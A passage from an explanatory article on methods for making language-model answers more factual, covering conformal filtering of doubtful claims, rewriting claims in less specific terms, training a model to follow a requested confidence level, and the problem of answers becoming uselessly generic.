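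5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a paragraph.

With 50 sample answers and a target of 80%, the right choice is the 41st-lowest threshold, because 51 × 0.8 is 40.8, which rounds up to 41. If a new question is of the same kind as the samples, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls at or below the 41st, which means everything left in the answer is true, is 41/51, or just over 80%.

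For biographies, this raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points, while keeping three quarters of the claims.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are useless. Random scores would raise the threshold, and the system would delete more true claims along with the false ones. How much of the answer remains therefore depends on how well the model judges its own claims.

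The guarantee is only an average over many questions, so answers about famous people could be right more than 80% of the time and answers about obscure people less often. It also fails if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the samples. An empty answer counts as correct, so a system could meet any target by deleting every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto found that most biographies lost about half of their claims, so their system wasn't relying on empty answers.

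Deleting a claim can also change what an answer is about. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name. The shortened answer mentions only one, a blues musician known as Sleepy John Estes. In mathematics, deleting one step may leave a later step without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with this by mapping which claims depend on which and requiring the remaining claims to make sense together. However, *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that this method assumes a correct map, which may not be available.

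### Rewriting a claim instead of deleting it

If the chatbot's answer contains the claim "Ellen Marsh was born on 9 June 1831", Mohri and Hashimoto's system can either keep or delete it. Deleting it also removes the fairly reliable information that she was born in the early 1830s. The method in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead rewrites doubtful claims in less specific terms.

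One method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. Starting with the most common answer, a language model adds the closest alternatives, then writes a statement that covers all of them. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the model adds 2019 next, even if 2016 is more common than 2019, because neighbouring years are easier to cover in one statement. A calibration step then determines how many of the 100 answers the statement must cover to reach the required accuracy.

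The language model that writes the statement tended to leave out answers it recognised as false, until Jiang and colleagues instructed it to treat the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes.

They also used the results to train a small model to rewrite claims directly. It left the date of American independence alone at every confidence level they show, but changed a more doubtful claim about a man called Miguel Díaz:

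| Confidence required | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| A guess | He was born on 8 May 1994 |
| Somewhat confident | He was born in 1994 |
| Confident | He was born on a day that isn't a common birthdate |

The second version is what a careful person might say. The third is true of so many people that it is useless, and it omits the year. Simply asking a model to be less specific worked even worse. The model often replaced names with "someone" or "something", whatever level of confidence the researchers requested.

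### Training a model to follow a stated level

These methods need many samples or a separate editing step for each answer. Gong, Chen and colleagues instead trained a model to adjust its own answers. In *Factuality on Demand* (February 2026), the user asks for a biography and adds a percentage, such as 80%, for how confident the model should be in what it includes. An answer passes if at least that share of its facts is correct according to Wikipedia. This lets the user choose the balance between accuracy and detail, which the combined rewards in the earlier training experiments fixed for everyone.

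To create the training examples, Gong and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 split each one into facts. Mistral then judged whether each fact was true, and the researchers used the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. They removed the least certain facts one at a time until the rest met the required percentage, and GPT-4 turned those into a paragraph. Repeating this for percentages from 10% to 100% gave about 3,300 training examples, each close to Mistral's own writing style.

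The table shows the percentage of biographies that met the requirement, for 183 new people:

| Required share of correct facts | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone didn't help, much as Moon found with stated thresholds. After training, 23.6% of the biographies written at the strictest level, which requires every fact to be correct, contained only verified facts, compared with none from either baseline. At the 80% level, the gain was less than three percentage points.

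The trained model met the 100% requirement more often than the 90% one, although any biography that meets the first also meets the second. The model wrote a new biography for each level, and it may have kept only its safest facts when asked for 100%. It could also follow the 90% instruction and still fail the test. If a biography had ten independent facts, each with a 90% chance of being right, it would miss the 90% target about a quarter of the time.

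Gong and colleagues report that training produced answers with more information at the same level of accuracy, but the advantage was small. They define informativeness in one place as the number of verified facts relative to the answer's length, and in another as the total number of facts, right or wrong. By the second definition, an invented fact makes an answer more informative.

The experiment tested one 7-billion-parameter model, and only on biographies. A larger model would probably know more and judge its own facts better, but these results don't show how closely it would follow the percentage. Unlike Mohri and Hashimoto's method, this one offers no guarantee.

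### When a coarse answer becomes a generic one

A less specific answer is always less likely to be wrong, so optimizing a system only for accuracy puts no limit on how vague its answers can become. "Earth" is a correct answer to the question of where someone was born. The test by Yona and colleagues accepts both "Friedrich Hayek" and "an economist" as answers to "Who is August von Hayek's child?" The second is true but would satisfy few people who asked that question.

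Yona and colleagues checked for generic answers by asking whether someone could have given the answer without seeing the name in the question. "Earth" fails because it answers "Where was X born?" for any person. About 6% of the answers in their sample failed, including "a music label" when the question was which music label represents a singer. This check resembles mutual information, so the old penalty on generic replies could help here, as long as the system checks accuracy separately.

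Ackerman and Goldsmith's work suggests another safeguard, a minimum level of informativeness below which the chatbot says "I don't know". The right minimum depends on who is asking, which a chatbot often can't tell. "The early 1830s" is probably enough for someone writing a leaflet about the lighthouse, but not for a genealogist looking for Ellen Marsh's baptism record.

If a genealogist asks for a woman's date of birth and a chatbot gives only the decade, the genealogist can't tell whether it doesn't have the exact date or left it out as unnecessary. The chatbot can prevent this confusion by saying what it lacks, as in "She was born in the early 1830s, but I don't know the exact date".
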